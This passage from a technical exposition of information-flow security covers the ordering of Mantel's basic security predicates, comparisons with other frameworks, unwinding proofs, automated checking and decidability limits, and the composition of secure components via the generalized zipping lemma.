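The implications between predicates order the eight properties in two chains, from strongest to weakest:

separability ⇒ nondeducibility on outputs ⇒ perfect security property ⇒ noninference ⇒ generalized noninference

forward correctability ⇒ generalized noninterference ⇒ interleaving-based generalized noninterference ⇒ generalized noninference

In the first chain, ρ grows at the first two steps, which weakens BSIA. The third step holds because BSD implies R, and the last holds because R still holds after some confidential events become don't-care events. In the second chain, the first step drops two predicates, the second permits more corrections, and the last holds because D implies R.

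The chains share only their weakest property. Alice's machine from the first section, which accepts one save and shows Bob an unrelated bit, satisfies separability but violates even the interleaving-based version of generalized noninference, because no correction can make a second save possible. Conversely, the audit server satisfies forward correctability automatically because it has no high-level inputs, but it violates noninference.

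Mantel's 2002 diagram has one more, unnamed combination above both chains, which consists of BSD and BSI under the view (L, ∅, H). It requires the system to be able to perform every high-level event, including every output, at any moment, which few useful systems can do.

The ordering of the properties changes if systems never refuse an input, as Zakinthinos and Lee assume, because the perfect security property then implies forward correctability. Suppose a high-level input is to be inserted into a trace. The perfect security property allows every later high-level event to be deleted first. The input is possible at that point by assumption, so BSIA then allows it to be inserted, with only low-level events after it. Deletion works the same way. Under this assumption, all the properties except noninference form a single chain of implications, and noninference branches off below the perfect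 security property.

McLean's ordering also places separability above generalized noninterference, but he does not assume that systems accept every input. His version of generalized noninterference takes the high-level inputs from another possible trace of the same system, so it never requires an input that the system would not accept. In MAKS, this corresponds to replacing I with IA and setting ρ = C. Alice's machine satisfies this version. The two orderings therefore differ only because they use the name "generalized noninterference" for different properties.

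### The pretty good security predicate

A kit can also produce new definitions. In the paper that introduced MAKS, for example, Mantel proposed the pretty good security predicate, which does not restrict non-critical information flow.

The table leaves room for such a definition because no row combines BSIA with the view (L, H \ HI, HI), which protects only high-level inputs. Every property that uses BSIA treats high-level outputs as secrets, and every property that uses BSI or I requires the system to accept all high-level inputs, or at least to be able to accept them after a correction. Combining this view with BSD and BSIA, where ρ = V ∪ N ∪ C, avoids both restrictions.

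This combination accepts all the harmless systems discussed so far:

- Alice's machine passes because the combination does not require a second save.
- Alice's notes about Bob's messages pass because secret inputs may depend on public events.
- The audit server and the journal pass because their records are don't-care events.

It still rejects the two leaky versions of Alice's machine. If the machine shows a 1 only after a save, BSD fails on ⟨save, show1⟩. If a save forces the bit to be 0, BSIA fails because ⟨save, show1⟩ is impossible.

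Both the perfect security property and generalized noninterference imply this combination, which in turn implies generalized noninference. For systems that never refuse a high-level input, it is equivalent to generalized noninterference, because BSI is BSIA plus that requirement. It is therefore useful mainly for systems that can refuse such inputs.

It can also miss a leak. Suppose the machine first chooses a bit internally and accepts a save only if the bit is 0. When Bob sees a 1, he knows that Alice did not save. BSIA does not detect this because a save is never possible after the machine chooses 1, and so is not admissible there. Removing the don't-care events from ρ fixes the problem, because a save is then admissible whichever bit the machine chose. But the new version also rejects a system in which a secret output blocks a later secret input, even if low-level observers can see nothing.

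### Other frameworks

McLean's *selective interleaving functions* combine two traces into a third. A function's type specifies whether each input and output channel takes its values from the first trace, the second, or neither, in which case the function may choose them freely. A system is secure if applying a suitable function to any two of its traces gives another of its traces. For separability, all high-level values come from the first trace and all low-level values from the second. Leaving the high-level outputs free gives generalized noninterference. If the first trace is always the one in which nothing happens, the same two types give noninference and generalized noninference, respectively.

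This explains four properties with few concepts. But Zakinthinos and Lee point out that it can't express the perfect security property, because a channel's type can't specify that some high-level outputs depend on low-level events and others do not. According to Mantel, it also can't express forward correctability, because that property's definition changes a trace one event at a time. McLean's traces are sequences of states, with a value for every channel at every step, so his definitions don't apply unchanged to event systems. Mantel therefore used Zakinthinos and Lee's event-based versions for his equivalences.

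Zakinthinos and Lee define security properties in terms of what the observer can infer. The *low-level equivalent set* of a trace contains all possible traces with the same low-level events. Under their definition, a condition is a security property if there is a predicate Q such that a system satisfies the condition exactly when all of its low-level equivalent sets satisfy Q. This covers conditions that MAKS can't express, such as a requirement that every observation be consistent with at least three possible traces with different numbers of high-level events.

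Taken literally, however, the definition excludes separability. Let h be a high-level output and l a low-level one, and consider three systems with the following possible traces:

1. ⟨⟩ and ⟨h⟩
2. ⟨⟩ and ⟨l⟩
3. ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩ and ⟨l⟩

Systems 1 and 2 satisfy separability, but system 3 does not, because ⟨h, l⟩ is impossible. The low-level equivalent sets of system 3 are {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩} and {⟨l⟩}. The first is also a low-level equivalent set of system 1, and the second of system 2. If Q holds for every low-level equivalent set of systems 1 and 2, it also holds for those of system 3. Q therefore cannot express separability or, by the same example, the perfect security property. Zakinthinos and Lee's formulas for both properties work only because they also refer to the system's complete set of traces. But if Q may refer to that set, any condition on a system counts as a security property.

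In his October 2000 paper, Mantel describes MAKS as an attempt to combine the advantages of these two frameworks. It can express the perfect security property, and, as in McLean's framework, each property corresponds to a way of closing a set of traces. The library still lacks some properties, including nondeducibility, which requires only that each high-level sequence fit somewhere into each low-level one. The insertion predicates are stricter, since an insertion must work at every point after the last confidential event where the inserted event is admissible.

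Riccardo Focardi and Roberto Gorrieri used process algebra, which describes a system as an expression built from actions, choices and parallel parts. Process algebra can compare systems by more than their traces. Under *weak bisimulation*, for example, two systems are equivalent only if each can match every step of the other, ignoring internal steps, and the resulting states are again equivalent. Suppose a server replies to Bob once and accepts one secret command, either before or after the reply. If the command comes first, the server may get stuck and never reply. Its traces are ⟨⟩, ⟨command⟩, ⟨reply⟩, ⟨command, reply⟩ and ⟨reply, command⟩, the same as those of a server that never gets stuck. No condition on traces can therefore detect that the command may stop the reply, but weak bisimulation can, because a stuck server can't match the reply of a server that isn't stuck.

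Zakinthinos and Lee object that Focardi and Gorrieri compare individual properties without defining what a security property is. Process algebra has good tool support, however. Grewe and colleagues list several programs that check particular properties automatically, but MAKS is meant to let users define their own properties, which these programs do not allow.

### Which definition to use

One objection to the framework is that it makes it easy to add definitions to a field that already had too many. For a single view, the 14 predicates have 16,383 non-empty combinations, not counting the choices of ρ and Γ. Many of these are equivalent, but nothing in the framework identifies the right one. Someone whose system fails one combination can look for a weaker one that the system satisfies and still call the result a proof of security.

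Mantel replies that the right choice depends on the application. Even Zakinthinos and Lee, who thought they had found the weakest definition that prevents all flow, do not recommend it for every system. They say a weaker property may be acceptable if there is little risk of malicious software inside the system, or if a component that someone wants to use does not satisfy the stronger one. They also argue that a framework should not exclude properties just because they seem uninteresting today.

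The reply is convincing for the examples in this section. Separability is wrong for a system that archives public messages, and generalized noninterference is wrong for one that has to refuse some inputs. MAKS also replaces the choice between eight named properties with more specific questions about which events are secret, whether their absence must be secret too, whether secret activity may depend on public activity, and whether the observer knows the system's internal state. People who know the application can answer these questions without knowing the literature, and a reviewer can challenge each answer separately. But the framework can't detect a wrong answer, so every proof may still succeed if a specifier classifies a secret event as a don't-care event.

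## Proving a predicate one transition at a time

To prove BSD directly from its definition, a verifier has to consider every possible trace that contains a secret event, delete the last such event and find a correction. Even system B, with one secret event h and one visible event l, has infinitely many possible traces, so the proof needs an induction on their length. A security property with two predicates needs two such inductions, and any change to the system can invalidate both. *Unwinding* moves the induction into a general theorem that only has to be proved once. For each system, the verifier then checks only single transitions between states.

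Goguen and Meseguer proposed unwinding for deterministic systems in 1984, and Mantel extended it to the basic security predicates in 2000. Mantel found it surprising that checking single transitions suffices to prove such a predicate, because a possibilistic property is a condition on a whole set of traces.

### State-event systems

Event systems have no states, so unwinding needs a richer model. A *state-event system* consists of a set S of states, an initial state s0, a set E of events with inputs and outputs marked as before, and a transition relation T. T contains triples (s, e, s′), each meaning that event e can take the system from s to s′. For each s and e there is at most one such s′, so the effect of an event in a given state is fixed, although several events may be possible in that state.

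The notation s –e→ s′ means that (s, e, s′) is in T, and s –τ→ s′ means that the events of the sequence τ, in order, lead from s to s′. A possible trace is any sequence of events that can happen from s0, and a state is *reachable* if some possible trace leads to it. The observer sees visible events but never states.

### The unwinding conditions

An *unwinding relation* ⋉ is a set of pairs of states. The intended reading of s ⋉ t is "whatever can be observed from s can also be observed from t", as long as no further confidential event occurs. The verifier chooses the relation, and a condition called *output-step consistency* (osc) ensures that it deserves this reading:

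osc: for all reachable s and t with s ⋉ t, and every e outside C with s –e→ s′, there are a sequence δ and a state t′ such that t –δ→ t′, s′ ⋉ t′, δ|C = ⟨⟩ and δ|V = ⟨e⟩|V.

If a non-confidential event e can happen in s, the system must be able to match it from t with a sequence of events δ and reach a state related to the one that e leads to from s. If e is visible, δ contains e and possibly some don't-care events. If e is a don't-care event, δ contains only don't-care events and may be empty.

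The empty relation satisfies osc trivially, so other conditions specify which pairs the relation must contain. These *local* conditions concern the states just before and just after a secret event:

- lrf (locally respects forwards): for every reachable s and every c ∈ C, if s –c→ s′, then s′ ⋉ s.
- lrb (locally respects backwards): for every reachable s and every c ∈ C, there is an s′ with s –c→ s′ and s ⋉ s′.
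- lrbe: the same as lrb, but only if c is ρ-admissible after some trace that leads to s.
- fcrf: for every reachable s, every c ∈ C ∩ Υ and every v ∈ V ∩ ∇, if s –c.v→ s′, then there are a δ with events only from N ∩ Δ and a state s″ such that s –δ.v→ s″ and s′ ⋉ s″.
- fcrb: for the same s, c and v, if s –v→ s′, then there are a δ with events only from N ∩ Δ and a state s″ such that s –c.δ.v→ s″ and s′ ⋉ s″.

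A sixth condition, fcrbe, is fcrb with the admissibility premise of lrbe.

Each of the 14 predicates follows from osc and one local condition. For the strict predicates, both conditions must hold under the view in which don't-care events are visible, because that view makes corrections impossible.

| Predicates | Local condition | View for both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| R, D, BSD | lrf | (V, N, C) |
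| I, BSI | lrb | (V, N, C) |
| IA, BSIA | lrbe | (V, N, C) |
| FCD | fcrf | (V, N, C) |
| FCI | fcrb | (V, N, C) |
| FCIA | fcrbe | (V, N, C) |
| SR, SD | lrf | (V ∪ N, ∅, C) |
| SI | lrb | (V ∪ N, ∅, C) |
| SIA | lrbe | (V ∪ N, ∅, C) |

For SIA, ρ must also pick the same set of events under both views.

The conditions mirror the predicates. For example, lrb requires every confidential event to be possible in every reachable state, just as BSI requires the system to be total in C. Only lrbe is not local, because admissibility depends on the traces that lead to a state and not just on the state. Mantel expected the version for ρ = C, which separability needs, to be difficult to use in practice. The difficulty disappears if ρ contains all events, because a confidential event is then admissible exactly where it is possible.

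### Why lrf and osc prove BSD

Suppose lrf and osc hold for some relation ⋉, and let β.c.α be a possible trace whose last confidential event is c. BSD requires a sequence α′ with the same visible events as α and no confidential events, such that β.α′ is a possible trace.

1. Let s be the state after β, and s′ the state after β.c. Since s –c→ s′, lrf gives s′ ⋉ s.
2. If α is empty, α′ = ⟨⟩ works.
3. Otherwise α starts with some event e, which is not confidential and can happen from s′. By osc, some δ that looks the same as e to the observer can happen from s, and the states after e and after δ are again related.
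4. The rest of α is one event shorter and starts from a related pair of states, so the same argument applies to it. By induction, the matching sequences δ for all the events of α, joined together, form α′.

For the other predicates, only the first step changes. For BSI, lrb provides a transition s –c→ s′ with s ⋉ s′, and the induction carries α over from s to s′. For FCD, fcrf covers both the secret event and the visible event after it, and the induction starts after the visible event.

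The logging server shows how osc handles don't-care events. It starts in state 0. A confidential command takes it to state 1, then a log entry takes it to state 2, and a visible reply takes it to state 3. It can also reply directly from state 0, which takes it to state 3. The only secret transition is the one from 0 to 1, so lrf requires 1 ⋉ 0. From state 1 the server can write a log entry, and osc lets state 0 match this with the empty sequence because the observer does not see the entry. The matching side stays in state 0, which requires 2 ⋉ 0. From state 2 the server can reply, and state 0 can match that with its own reply, which requires 3 ⋉ 3. Nothing can happen from state 3, so the relation with these three pairs proves BSD.

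### System B as a two-state machine

Two states are enough to produce the traces of system B, where l cannot occur after an h. In the initial state q0, the event l leaves the state unchanged and h leads to q1. In q1, only h is possible, and it leaves the state unchanged.

For BSD, lrf requires q1 ⋉ q0 because of the transition from q0 to q1, and q1 ⋉ q1 because of the loop. No visible or don't-care event can happen in q1, so there is nothing to match and osc holds. Checking these two pairs of states therefore proves BSD for an infinite set of traces, and D and R follow.

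For BSI, lrb requires q0 ⋉ q1, because h leads from q0 to q1. But l can happen in q0 and not in q1, and there are no don't-care events that could help, so osc fails. Every relation that satisfies lrb contains this pair, so no relation satisfies both conditions. This result agrees with the earlier check on traces.

### Why the relation is an ordering

Unwinding conditions for deterministic systems, such as those John Rushby published in 1992, use an equivalence relation. They require the states before and after a secret event to be equivalent for the observer. Mantel instead uses an ordering, which need not hold in both directions, because each dimension of possibilistic security needs only one.

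If ⋉ had to be an equivalence relation, every proof of BSD would also prove a version of BSIA. Symmetry means that s′ ⋉ s implies s ⋉ s′, so lrf implies lrbe for the ρ that contains all events. When all high-level events are confidential, BSD and this version of BSIA together make up the perfect security property. A verifier who wanted only noninference would therefore have to prove the perfect security property, which many systems that satisfy noninference don't have. System B, for example, satisfies noninference but not the perfect security property. A symmetric relation that contains q1 ⋉ q0 also contains q0 ⋉ q1, and that pair violates osc.

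With orderings, the verifier can also choose a separate relation for each predicate. Small relations are easier to check, since osc has to hold for every pair in them.

### When the conditions are also necessary

By the unwinding theorems, the conditions imply the predicates. If there are no don't-care events, the converse also holds for BSD, BSI and BSIA. Mantel proves this by taking the intended reading of ⋉ as its definition, so s ⋉ t means that every sequence without confidential events that can happen from s can also happen from t. This relation satisfies osc. It also satisfies lrf when BSD holds. To prove this, suppose s –c→ s′ and let β be a trace that leads to s. If α contains no confidential events and can happen from s′, then β.c.α is possible. By BSD, β.α is possible too, since there are no don't-care events to correct. Hence α can happen from s, so s′ ⋉ s.

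For such systems, proving that no suitable relation exists also proves that the predicate fails, as with BSI and system B. The same is true of SD, SI and SIA for any system, because their conditions use a view without don't-care events. It is not true of R, because R has the same conditions as BSD, and those conditions cannot prove R for a system that satisfies R but not BSD.

With don't-care events, the conditions can fail even for BSD itself when BSD holds. Suppose a server shows a visible notice, *ready*, and then a visible answer, *yes* or *no*. If it has received a confidential command, it settles on the answer only after the notice. Otherwise it settles on the answer beforehand, through a don't-care event *pick-yes* or *pick-no*. Its longest traces are:

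- ⟨command, ready, yes⟩ and ⟨command, ready, no⟩
- ⟨pick-yes, ready, yes⟩ and ⟨pick-no, ready, no⟩

BSD holds because the correction can replace the command with whichever pick fits the answer. But lrf requires the state after the command to be related to the initial state, and osc then requires the initial state to match *ready*. After the command and *ready*, both answers are still possible. From the initial state, the only ways to reach *ready* are ⟨pick-yes, ready⟩ and ⟨pick-no, ready⟩, and each leaves only one possible answer. Neither resulting state can match both answers, so no relation satisfies both lrf and osc. Under BSD, the verifier can choose the correction after seeing the whole trace, whereas osc requires a choice after each event.

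This problem is well known in proofs that a program implements a specification. The standard technique for such proofs, *forward simulation*, matches each step of the program with steps of the specification, starting from the beginning. Mantel showed that unwinding is the same technique applied to two states of one system. Don't-care events act as internal steps, visible events act as external steps, and confidential events are disabled. The local condition relates the two starting states, and osc provides the step-by-step matching. The unwinding theorem therefore follows from the soundness of forward simulation, and the failure above is explained by the technique's incompleteness when there are hidden steps.

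The correspondence also suggests a remedy in *backward simulation*, which matches steps from the end of a run towards its beginning. The later steps are then already fixed when an earlier one has to be chosen. Nancy Lynch and Frits Vaandrager had shown that forward and backward simulation, combined through an intermediate system, can prove every valid refinement. Mantel points out that this also gives a complete method for the security predicates, but he did not write out the resulting conditions.

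Another option is to change the definition of security. *Bisimulation and Unwinding for Verifying Possibilistic Security Properties*, by Bossi, Focardi and colleagues, uses process algebra and compares systems by weak bisimulation instead of by traces. One of its properties, P_BNDC, requires that whenever a high-level action leads from one state to another, the system could also have reached a state equivalent to the second by internal steps alone. Two states are equivalent here if they are weakly bisimilar once high-level actions are blocked. This unwinding condition is both necessary and sufficient, and a program can check it in time polynomial in the number of states. But bisimulation compares systems one step at a time, so P_BNDC rejects the server with the early and late choices, even though the server's visible traces are the same with and without the command.

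### The machine-checked theorems

Grewe and colleagues proved all 14 unwinding theorems in Isabelle/HOL, along with 11 composition theorems, which are about connecting components and cover every predicate except D, I and IA. The one error they had to repair was in the proof of the Generalized Zipping Lemma, which is used only for the composition results, so there is little reason to doubt the theorems.

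The formal theorem for BSD is also slightly more general than Mantel's original from 2000. It accepts any relation between states that satisfies lrf and osc, whereas the original required the relation to be reflexive and transitive. The three pairs for the logging server are therefore enough without any additions.

A user of the formalization describes a system and a relation in Isabelle, proves the two conditions with the proof assistant's general tools, and gets a machine-checked proof of the predicate. The user still has to find the relation, which is the hard part of the proof for a large system. By 2018, nobody had used the formalization to verify a large application. Andrei Popescu and others had verified a conference management system and a social media platform in Isabelle, but with a different framework, Bounded-Deducibility Security, which has no building blocks for assembling new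 properties.

### Checking finite-state systems automatically

For a system with finitely many states, a program can find the relation. It starts with all pairs of reachable states and repeatedly deletes pairs that violate osc, until none do. The remaining pairs form the largest relation that satisfies osc. Adding pairs never makes lrf or lrb fail, so if the local condition fails for this relation, it fails for every other such relation. But if the system has don't-care events, the predicate may still hold even when the local condition fails.

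In *An Automata Based Approach for Verifying Information Flow Properties*, D'Souza, Raghavendra and Sprick (2005) avoided this gap by working with the set of traces instead of the states. They expressed each predicate as an inclusion between two sets of sequences, both derived from Tr by simple operations. SD, for example, holds if deleting the last confidential event from a possible trace always leaves a possible trace.

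BSD needs a little more, because it allows corrections only after the deleted event. D'Souza and colleagues put a marker • at that point:

1. In every possible trace with a confidential event, replace the last one with •, and delete all don't-care events after the marker.
2. Separately, insert • at any point in any possible trace, and again delete all don't-care events after it.
3. BSD holds exactly if every sequence from the first step also appears in the second.

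For the server with the early and late choices, the first step turns ⟨command, ready, yes⟩ into ⟨•, ready, yes⟩. The second step produces the same sequence from ⟨pick-yes, ready, yes⟩ by placing the marker in front and deleting the pick. The other traces work the same way, so this method proves BSD where unwinding could not.

If the system has finitely many states, finite automata can recognise both sets. The automaton for the first step consists of two copies of the system. It starts in the first copy, and wherever the system has a confidential transition, it can output the marker instead and move to the second copy, which has no confidential transitions and where don't-care transitions are silent. Standard algorithms can decide whether one automaton accepts only sequences that the other also accepts, and if it doesn't, they produce a sequence that shows the leak.

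The method is complete for all the predicates and hence for every property assembled from them. Its running time can be exponential in the number of states, because testing the inclusion requires an automaton for the complement of the second set. *Verification of Information Flow Properties under Rational Observation* places the predicates in a larger class of properties whose checking problem is PSPACE-complete for finite-state systems. Memory polynomial in the size of the problem is therefore enough to check any property in the class, and the hardest of these checks are as hard as any problem that can be solved with that much memory.

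Few tools check the predicates themselves. Of the tools that Grewe and colleagues surveyed in 2018, only the UMLsec tool and its successor CARiSMA could check some of the MAKS predicates, for designs written in the modelling language UML. Grewe and colleagues named integrating the automata-based method into their Isabelle formalization as future work.

### Where automatic checking becomes impossible

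Programs with recursive procedure calls need a stack of unlimited depth, so a finite-state system can't model them. A *pushdown system* adds such a stack to a finite set of control states. *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties* (D'Souza, Holla and colleagues, 2008) proved that no algorithm can decide any of the 14 predicates for all pushdown systems.

Their proof for D starts from a problem that no algorithm can solve: whether a given Turing machine accepts any input at all. From the machine, they construct a pushdown system that outputs sequences of machine configurations, in visible events. Each sequence begins with a starting configuration and ends with an accepting one. There are two kinds:

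- After a secret event c, the system may output any such sequence, whether or not each configuration really follows from the one before.
- Without c, it may output only sequences that contain at least one error.

Deleting c from a trace leaves a possible trace if the sequence contains an error. A sequence with no error records an accepting run of the machine, and the system cannot produce it without c. D therefore holds if and only if the machine accepts nothing. A stack is enough for this construction because the system has to get only one step wrong, which requires comparing only two neighbouring configurations. The same system works for R, SR, SD and BSD, and variants of it work for the other predicates.

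This left open whether the well-known security properties are also undecidable, because a combination of predicates can be easier to decide than its parts. For example, one predicate might rule out all the difficult cases of another. D'Souza, Holla and colleagues (2011) settled the question by showing that none of the trace-based properties they considered is decidable for pushdown systems.

D'Souza and Raghavendra (2016) proved that several well-known properties are undecidable even for systems whose only unlimited memory is a single counter rather than a stack. They also studied *visibly pushdown systems*, in which each event determines whether the stack grows, shrinks or stays the same. Some properties remain undecidable for these systems, but all the ones they studied become decidable if confidential events never use the stack. A recursive program meets this condition if its secret actions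 are neither calls nor returns.

Even for finite-state systems, decidability depends on the property. D'Souza and colleagues defined *weak non-inference*, which requires that for every possible trace with confidential events, another possible trace has the same visible events and a different sequence of confidential ones. The observer therefore never knows the exact sequence of confidential events. Weak non-inference is weaker than noninference, yet no algorithm can decide it for all finite-state systems.

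The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is to decide whether some sequence of numbers spells out the same text from two numbered lists of words. No algorithm can decide this in general. The proof encodes the problem in a finite system that shows the numbers to the observer and spells out the words in secret events, using either the first list throughout or the second. From a complete sequence of numbers, the observer can narrow the secret down to two texts. If the two are equal, he knows the secret exactly, so weak non-inference fails precisely when the problem has a solution.

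No combination of the 14 predicates using "and", "or" and "not" expresses weak non-inference, because any such combination would be decidable for finite-state systems and weak non-inference is not. The predicates are therefore checkable partly because they can express only a limited range of properties.

### General logics for sets of traces

The predicates are *hyperproperties*, which are properties of sets of traces rather than of single traces. One can write hyperproperties in a general logic and build one algorithm for that logic, instead of a separate algorithm for each hyperproperty. HyperLTL is one such logic. It adds the quantifiers "for every trace" and "there is a trace" to linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for properties of single traces.

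This generality makes checking harder. *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (2026) reports that checking a finite-state system is PSPACE-complete for LTL but Tower-complete for HyperLTL, so no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time for HyperLTL. The number of nested exponentials grows with the number of times a formula switches between universal and existential quantifiers. Each basic security predicate switches only once, from "for every possible trace" to "there is a corrected one", so the specialised method for these predicates needs only a single exponential.

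HyperLTL also compares traces position by position, so deleting an event from one trace misaligns everything after it. *Asynchronous* logics suit perturbations and corrections better because they let traces advance at different speeds.

Undecidability limits the general logics on recursive programs, as it does the predicates. When a stack is added, LTL model checking remains decidable, though it becomes EXPTIME-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. HyperLTL model checking becomes undecidable, even for formulas that only require two traces with a certain relationship to exist. According to *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties*, the asynchronous logic mumbling H_μ is decidable for visibly pushdown systems if the compared traces meet certain synchronization assumptions.

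## When predicates survive the connection of two components

If several vendors build a system, each can prove its own component secure but may not want to reveal how it works. The proofs are then useful only if the whole system is secure whenever its components are. However, two components can each satisfy a basic security predicate while the system formed by connecting them does not.

### Two secure components that leak together

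Component 1 has a secret input h, a visible output l1 and a message m that it sends to component 2. These events can occur in any order and any number of times, except that l1 can occur only after an h or m. The view of component 1 is V1 = {l1}, N1 = {m} and C1 = {h}.

Component 1 satisfies BSD. Deleting an h requires a correction only if no other h or m comes before l1, as in ⟨h, l1⟩. The correction replaces the deleted h with an m, giving ⟨m, l1⟩.

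Component 2 receives m and has a visible output l2, which it can produce only before the first m. Its view is V2 = {l2}, N2 = ∅ and C2 = {m}. It is system B from the section on the predicates with the events renamed, so it also satisfies BSD.

In the connected system, the observer sees l1 and l2, the only secret is h, and m is a don't-care event. The trace ⟨h, l1, l2⟩ is possible because component 1 can perform ⟨h, l1⟩ and component 2 can perform ⟨l2⟩. Without h, component 1 must send m before l1, and component 2 can't perform l2 after m. An observer who sees l1 and then l2 therefore knows that h has occurred. The system violates even R, the weakest deletion predicate, although both components satisfy BSD.

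The leak disappears if component 2 can show l2 at any time. The trace ⟨m, l1, l2⟩ is then possible and explains the observation without h. The new component 2 also satisfies BSI, because an additional m never prevents an l2.

The failure comes from the shared event m. Component 1 corrects for the deletion of h by inserting an m. Component 2 takes part in every m, so this correction perturbs its trace as well. BSD covers only deletions, so proving it for component 2 does not show that component 2 can correct for an additional m.

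### Matching the three views

A proof about a connected system involves three views: (V, N, C) for the whole system, (V1, N1, C1) for component 1 and (V2, N2, C2) for component 2. Let E1 and E2 be the components' sets of events. The views have to fit together in a way that Mantel calls *proper separation of views*:

- V ∩ E1 = V1 and V ∩ E2 = V2.
- C ∩ E1 ⊆ C1 and C ∩ E2 ⊆ C2.
- N1 ∩ N2 = ∅.

The first requirement ensures that the observer can see the same events in all three proofs. Suppose the observer of the whole system could see the messages between the components. If he saw an l1 without an earlier m, he would know that h had occurred. The proof for component 1 would not rule out this inference, because it assumes that m is invisible.

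The second requirement ensures that the components protect every secret of the whole system. If the view of component 1 classified h as a don't-care event, component 1 would have no confidential events and would satisfy every predicate automatically. But a component may protect more than the whole system requires, as in the example, where m is confidential for component 2 but not for the connected system.

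The third requirement says that a shared event that is neither visible nor secret in the whole system must be confidential for at least one component. It can be a don't-care event for the other, but if it were one for both, both proofs could leave it out. For example, if m were a don't-care event for component 2 as well, the original component 2 would have no confidential events and would satisfy all 14 predicates, so the leak would go undetected.

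Sometimes the views do not match because one component's proof treats a shared event as visible and the other's treats it as confidential. Mantel points out that this need not invalidate the existing proofs. If the observer of the whole system can't see the event, it can move from visible to don't-care in the first proof, since BSD and BSI still hold for an observer who sees less.

### Well-behaved composition

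Proper separation is not enough, because the views in the example satisfy it. The components must also be able to absorb each other's corrections. Grewe and colleagues use a condition called *well-behaved composition*, which holds if at least one of four alternatives does:

1. **No shared corrections.** N1 ∩ E2 = ∅ and N2 ∩ E1 = ∅.
2. **Corrections pass from component 2 to component 1.** N1 ∩ E2 = ∅, and component 1 is total in C1 ∩ N2 and satisfies BSIA for some ρ1.
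3. **Corrections pass from component 1 to component 2.** N2 ∩ E1 = ∅, and component 2 is total in C2 ∩ N1 and satisfies BSIA for some ρ2.
4. **Corrections pass in both directions.** Each component meets the requirements of totality and BSIA from alternatives 2 and 3, and also satisfies FCIA with suitable parameters.

According to *Theory CompositionBase*, a file in the Isabelle formalization, both this condition and proper separation are definitions from Mantel's 2003 thesis.

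The set C2 ∩ N1 contains exactly the shared events that component 1 may use in its corrections. Proper separation prevents such an event from being visible or a don't-care event in component 2, so it must be confidential there. In the example, C2 ∩ N1 = {m}.

The example can therefore satisfy only alternative 3 or 4. Both require component 2 to satisfy BSIA, which the original component violates for every ρ, as system B does. The repaired component 2 satisfies alternative 3, because it accepts an m at any time and no m affects its possible visible behavior.

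Reclassifying m does not help the original pair. If m is visible, or confidential for component 1, component 1 has no don't-care events left. It can no longer correct the deletion of h from ⟨h, l1⟩, so it violates BSD, and the leak shows up in the proof for component 1 instead.

Totality matters even when BSIA holds. Suppose component 2 can show l2 at any time but never accepts an m. It satisfies BSIA for every ρ, because an event that is never possible is never admissible. But because component 2 refuses m, component 1 can never send it in the connected system, so l1 always reveals h.

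Totality also explains why any choice of ρ works. An event that component 2 can never refuse is possible, and hence admissible, after every trace, whatever ρ is. BSIA therefore always allows the relevant events to be inserted.

Mantel's 2002 version of these conditions is stricter. It requires BSI, which is equivalent to BSIA and totality in all of the component's confidential events, whereas the later version requires BSIA and totality only in the shared corrections. Suppose the repaired component 2 also has a secret save button that works only once. The component violates BSI because a second save is impossible, so the 2002 conditions do not apply. The later conditions still apply because component 1 never uses a save in a correction. For the same reason, the fourth alternative required FCI in 2002 and now requires the weaker FCIA.

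### The generalized zipping lemma

The results about connected components all depend on one lemma, which constructs a trace of the whole system from one trace of each component. Johnson and Thayer introduced this technique in 1988 as the zipping lemma, but their version works only for forward correctability. Mantel found the idea applies much more widely. He compares the construction to closing a zipper, where the two sides are the component traces and the closed part is the system trace.

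Let τ be the part that is already closed, and let t1 and t2 be the two open sides. Let λ be the sequence of visible events that the observer should see from now on. The *generalized zipping lemma* assumes proper separation, well-behaved composition and the following:

- Component 1 can perform τ|E1 followed by t1, and component 2 can perform τ|E2 followed by t2.
- Each side shows its part of λ: t1|V = λ|E1 and t2|V = λ|E2.
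- Neither side contains events that its own component treats as confidential: t1|C1 = ⟨⟩ and t2|C2 = ⟨⟩.

The lemma then provides a sequence t such that τ.t is a possible trace of the whole system, t|V = λ and t|C = ⟨⟩. In t, the observer sees exactly λ and no secret events occur. The don't-care events in t may differ from those in t1 and t2.

#### No shared corrections

The machine-checked proof in theory *GeneralizedZippingLemma* handles this case by induction on the length of λ. If λ is empty, t can be empty too, and any don't-care events left in t1 and t2 can be dropped. Otherwise, let v be the first event of λ.

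Suppose both components take part in v. Then t1 has the form r1.v.s1 and t2 has the form r2.v.s2, where r1 and r2 are the events before v. Since r1 and r2 contain no visible or confidential events, they consist of don't-care events, which the components don't share. Each can therefore occur without affecting the other component. The closed part becomes τ.r1.r2.v, and the argument continues with s1, s2 and a λ that is one event shorter. If only component 1 takes part in v, the closed part becomes τ.r1.v, and t2 stays as it is.

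#### Corrections in one direction

Suppose that component 1 has shared don't-care events but component 2 has none, as in the example. Some events in r1 may require component 2 to take part. Component 2 treats these events as confidential, but t2 contains no confidential events, so r1 and t2 cannot be combined yet.

The solution is to insert the missing events at the start of t2. Totality makes them admissible, and BSIA allows the insertion. They must be inserted from left to right, because BSIA allows an event to be inserted only after the last confidential one. Each insertion may change the don't-care events later in t2, but those are private to component 2, so component 1 is unaffected and the construction can continue as before.

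In the example with the repaired component 2, the goal is to explain ⟨h, l1, l2⟩ without h, so τ is empty and λ = ⟨l1, l2⟩. BSD for component 1 gives t1 = ⟨m, l1⟩, and t2 is ⟨l2⟩.

1. The first visible event is l1, and r1 = ⟨m⟩.
2. Component 2 has to take part in this m, so BSIA inserts it into t2, which gives ⟨m, l2⟩.
3. The closed part becomes ⟨m, l1⟩, and only l2 remains.
4. Adding l2 gives ⟨m, l1, l2⟩, a possible trace of the whole system.

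With the original component 2, the second step fails because ⟨m, l2⟩ is not possible.

#### Corrections in both directions

If both components have shared don't-care events, the corrections may never end. Inserting an event into t2 may require a correction that affects component 1, whose own correction may then affect component 2 again, and so on.

For example, suppose component 1 sends a message a, component 2 sends a message b, and both take part in a visible event v. Component 1 also has a secret input h. After an h or a b, component 1 must send an a before it can do v. After an a, component 2 must send a b before it can do v. Each component satisfies BSD and BSI, because component 1 can always correct a change by sending an a, and component 2 by sending a b. Once they are connected, every a requires a b before v can occur, and every b requires another a. After an h, v can therefore never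 occur, so an observer who sees v knows that h has not occurred. McCullough showed in 1987 that generalized noninterference, which consists of BSD and BSI, can fail when components form a loop.

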